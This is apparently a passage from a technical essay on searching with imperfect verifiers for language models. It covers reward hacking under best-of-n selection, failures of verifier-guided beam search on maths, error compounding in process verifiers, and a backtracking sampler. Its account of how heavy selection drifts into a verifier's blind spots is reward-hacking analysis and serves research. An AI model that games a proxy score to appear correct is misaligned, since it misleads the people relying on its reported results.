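Suppose the responses between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the verifier's scores are correct and all others, including the top 5%, are wrong. The chance that the highest-scoring of $n$ independent samples is correct is then $0.95^n - 0.5^n$. It rises from 45% with one sample to 75% with four, then drops to 60% with ten and 8% with fifty.

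Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that this curve turns at most once, whatever the true reward. The true reward may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for cases where more samples always help.

The theorem is also too general as stated. If the top 0.01% of responses in the example are also correct, the chance of success still reaches 75% at four samples and falls below 2% at 100, but it climbs back to 63% at 10,000. The curve changes direction at most once if $r(u)$ does. If the curve turns more than once, the paper's tuning method could settle on the wrong point, because it looks for a place where the curve levels off. It also needs a sample of true rewards.

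For their main experiment, they drew 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and scored the responses with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs with 25% label noise, the true reward peaked and then fell. It stayed near its peak when they replaced best-of-n with a softer selection rule, similar to the robot planner's, that weights each response by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ with a tuned $\lambda$. In an artificial test where the proxy ranked only the top 5% of responses backwards, the tuned rule got about 10% more reward than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more samples.

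### Choosing among unfinished solutions

Best-of-n scores only complete solutions, whereas beam search scores partial ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models. After each step, their program keeps the $b$ highest-scoring partial solutions and continues each in eight ways. They used two kinds of verifier, one that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer and one that judges whether each step is correct.

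They compared the $b$ solutions from beam search with $b$ independent solutions from the same model, and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right. These are the differences for DeepSeekMath, one of the models, on the five difficulty levels of MATH, with the verifier that estimates the chance of success. A positive number means beam search solved more problems.

| Solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
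|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6% | +23.0% | +21.3% | +17.7% | +7.0% |
| 32 | −3.1% | −6.0% | −15.6% | −19.3% | −23.9% |

The verifier helps at every difficulty level with a single solution, but with 32, beam search does worse than independent sampling, and the gap is larger on harder problems. On GSM8K, beam search with the verifier that judges steps was more than 20 percentage points ahead with one solution. It had fallen behind by the time the number of solutions reached 16, and was about 5 points behind at 32.

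Beam search improved as the number of solutions grew, but more slowly than independent sampling. The measure also favours independent solutions, because they are more varied than solutions that may share their first steps. The evidence of harm was clearer when Yu and colleagues still kept eight partial solutions per step but chose them from more candidates. Beam search then solved no more problems than before, and sometimes fewer.

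They traced most failures to the choice of candidates. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the first verifier, the program at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. They identified these by having the model finish each partial solution several times. The verifier had therefore ranked the candidates wrongly. It may have overrated the bad ones or underrated the good ones.

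Choosing candidates by a weighted random draw raised the share of steps at which a good candidate survived by up to 12 percentage points. Even the most random version tested did better than keeping the verifier's top eight. In that version, if scores lie between 0 and 1, no candidate gets more than about 11% more weight than another. But a step passes the test if just one of the eight candidates is good, so a varied selection has an advantage over an accurate but repetitive one.

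Yu and colleagues didn't test larger verifiers, which might fail less often. The results with larger reward models on GSM8K point that way.

### Small errors in a long response

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier whose errors are small at every step can still cause a large error over a long response. The goal in this work is to sample from the right distribution rather than to find the highest-scoring response. For example, if a response has to meet some condition, each valid response should appear in proportion to how often the language model itself would write it.

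Let $V(y)$ be the probability that the model produces a valid response if it continues the partial response $y$ in its usual way. This averages over all the model's possible continuations rather than taking the best one. A program that knows $V$ exactly can multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by $V$ of the text with that token added, then sample a token in proportion to these products. Its responses then have exactly the model's distribution conditioned on the response being valid.

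Suppose the model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a valid response contains no *c*. A correct program would pick *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier scores every text that ends in *a* 10% too high, the program picks *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%.

| Length of response | Average number of a's, correct | Average number of a's, with the verifier | Standard deviation |
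|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 |

The error is hard to notice at 100 letters, but at 10,000 letters the two distributions hardly overlap. For an error of $\varepsilon$ per step and a response of $H$ tokens, the distance between the distributions grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum. Every response is still valid, so a benchmark that only counted valid responses would show no problem.

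In the other example, the response is a string of 0s and 1s, and the right distribution has a 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier's values are exact but arrive one symbol late, so the program gets no help in choosing the next symbol and picks 0 and 1 equally often. The score shows whether a choice was good only after the program has added another symbol, when it can no longer change that choice. The horizon effect in chess also involves information that arrives too late.

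### Sampling with backtracking

To use late information, the program has to be able to delete what it has written. Rohatgi and colleagues call their method VGB. It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for a problem in counting and sampling. At each step the program stays where it is with probability 1/2, which ensures that the walk settles down in the long run. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one, with these weights:

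- For adding a token, the weight is the model's probability for the token times the verifier's value $\hat V$ of the longer text.
- For deleting the last token, the weight is $\hat V$ of the current text.

Suppose the verifier values the current text at 0.5, and two equally likely next tokens lead to texts valued at 0.2 and 0.4. The weights are 0.1 and 0.2 for adding these tokens and 0.5 for deleting one, so the program deletes in 62.5% of its moves. If the values of the two longer texts are accurate, the current text is really worth their average, 0.3, and at that value the program would delete in only half of its moves. Overrating the current text therefore makes the program more likely to back out of it.

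The program also enters an overrated text more often, and in the long run the two effects cancel. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $y$. In the long run, the walk adds the last token of $y$ as often as it deletes it, at a rate proportional to $P(y)\hat V(y)$. Nothing follows a complete response, so the walk spends time there in proportion to $P(y)$ times the response's final score. If the final scores are exact, errors in the earlier values change how long the walk takes to settle but not the relative time it spends at different complete responses.

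Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this time is manageable if every value is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth. Apart from logarithmic factors, the walk needs about

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

steps. It may stop at an unfinished response, so the program may have to repeat it up to about $H$ times. If values can be off by a factor of two, the bound is 16 times as large as with exact values. Sampling complete responses until one is valid can take far longer. In the example with three letters, only about one response in $4 \times 10^{17}$ has no c if responses are 100 letters long.

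The guarantee gives little protection against a blind spot. If the verifier overrates some texts a thousandfold, $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ is $10^{12}$. A second theorem allows large errors in rare places and doesn't require exact final scores. It guarantees only that most good responses don't become much rarer than they should be, and the number of steps grows with $H^5$, which is $10^{10}$ for 100 tokens. The program could then use best-of-n to pick from the results.

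The experiments were small. In the three-letter task with a trained verifier, backtracking came closer to the right distribution than sampling without it, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model completed strings of brackets, no setting of either of two other methods clearly beat backtracking on both accuracy and variety. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model writing test cases for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70 but made little difference to the types of object in the tests or the number of distinct tests.

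Backtracking usually took more computation. To save time, the program stopped at the first complete response instead of letting the walk settle, which Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge can bias the results. The experiments therefore don't test the theorems directly. They also didn't include the long mathematical solutions that beam search had trouble with.

### No opponent, and sometimes an exact check

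Unlike a chess program, a language model solving a maths problem has no opponent whose best reply could lower an inflated score. But there is also no adversary steering the search towards answers the verifier misjudges, as there was with KataGo.

A language model mostly proposes plausible text, whereas a chess program considers every legal move, including absurd ones. If the model would write a certain misleading response once in a billion attempts, best-of-n with 1,000 samples will almost never return it. Selecting at every step weakens this protection, as it does with quantilisation. Keeping one candidate out of eight at each of ten steps can make a response up to about a billion times as likely.

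The most important difference is that some tasks have an exact check of the final answer, such as a proof checker for formal proofs. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of finding a proof, the chance of finding at least one is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99.99% after 1,000. The checker never accepts a wrong proof, so more samples can't make the result worse. Yu and colleagues point out that in such tasks, solving a problem in at least one attempt is as good as solving it outright. In their experiments, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising with more independent samples.

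Wei and colleagues also find that tree search works best when a task has a reliable final check. They put the typical gains in mathematics and programming at 10–40% over a single response without search. That range doesn't show whether the gains continue with more search. In mathematics, comparing the final number with a known answer works only on problems that someone has already solved.

A pass-or-fail check can help even if it is imperfect. Suppose 1% of responses are correct, all correct responses pass, and 1% of wrong responses also pass. If the program picks at random among the responses that pass, about half of its picks are correct, whether it draws 100 samples or 10,000. More samples make it more likely that at least one response passes. If the program instead returns the response with the highest graded score, more samples also make it more likely that this response comes from one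 of the verifier's blind spots.
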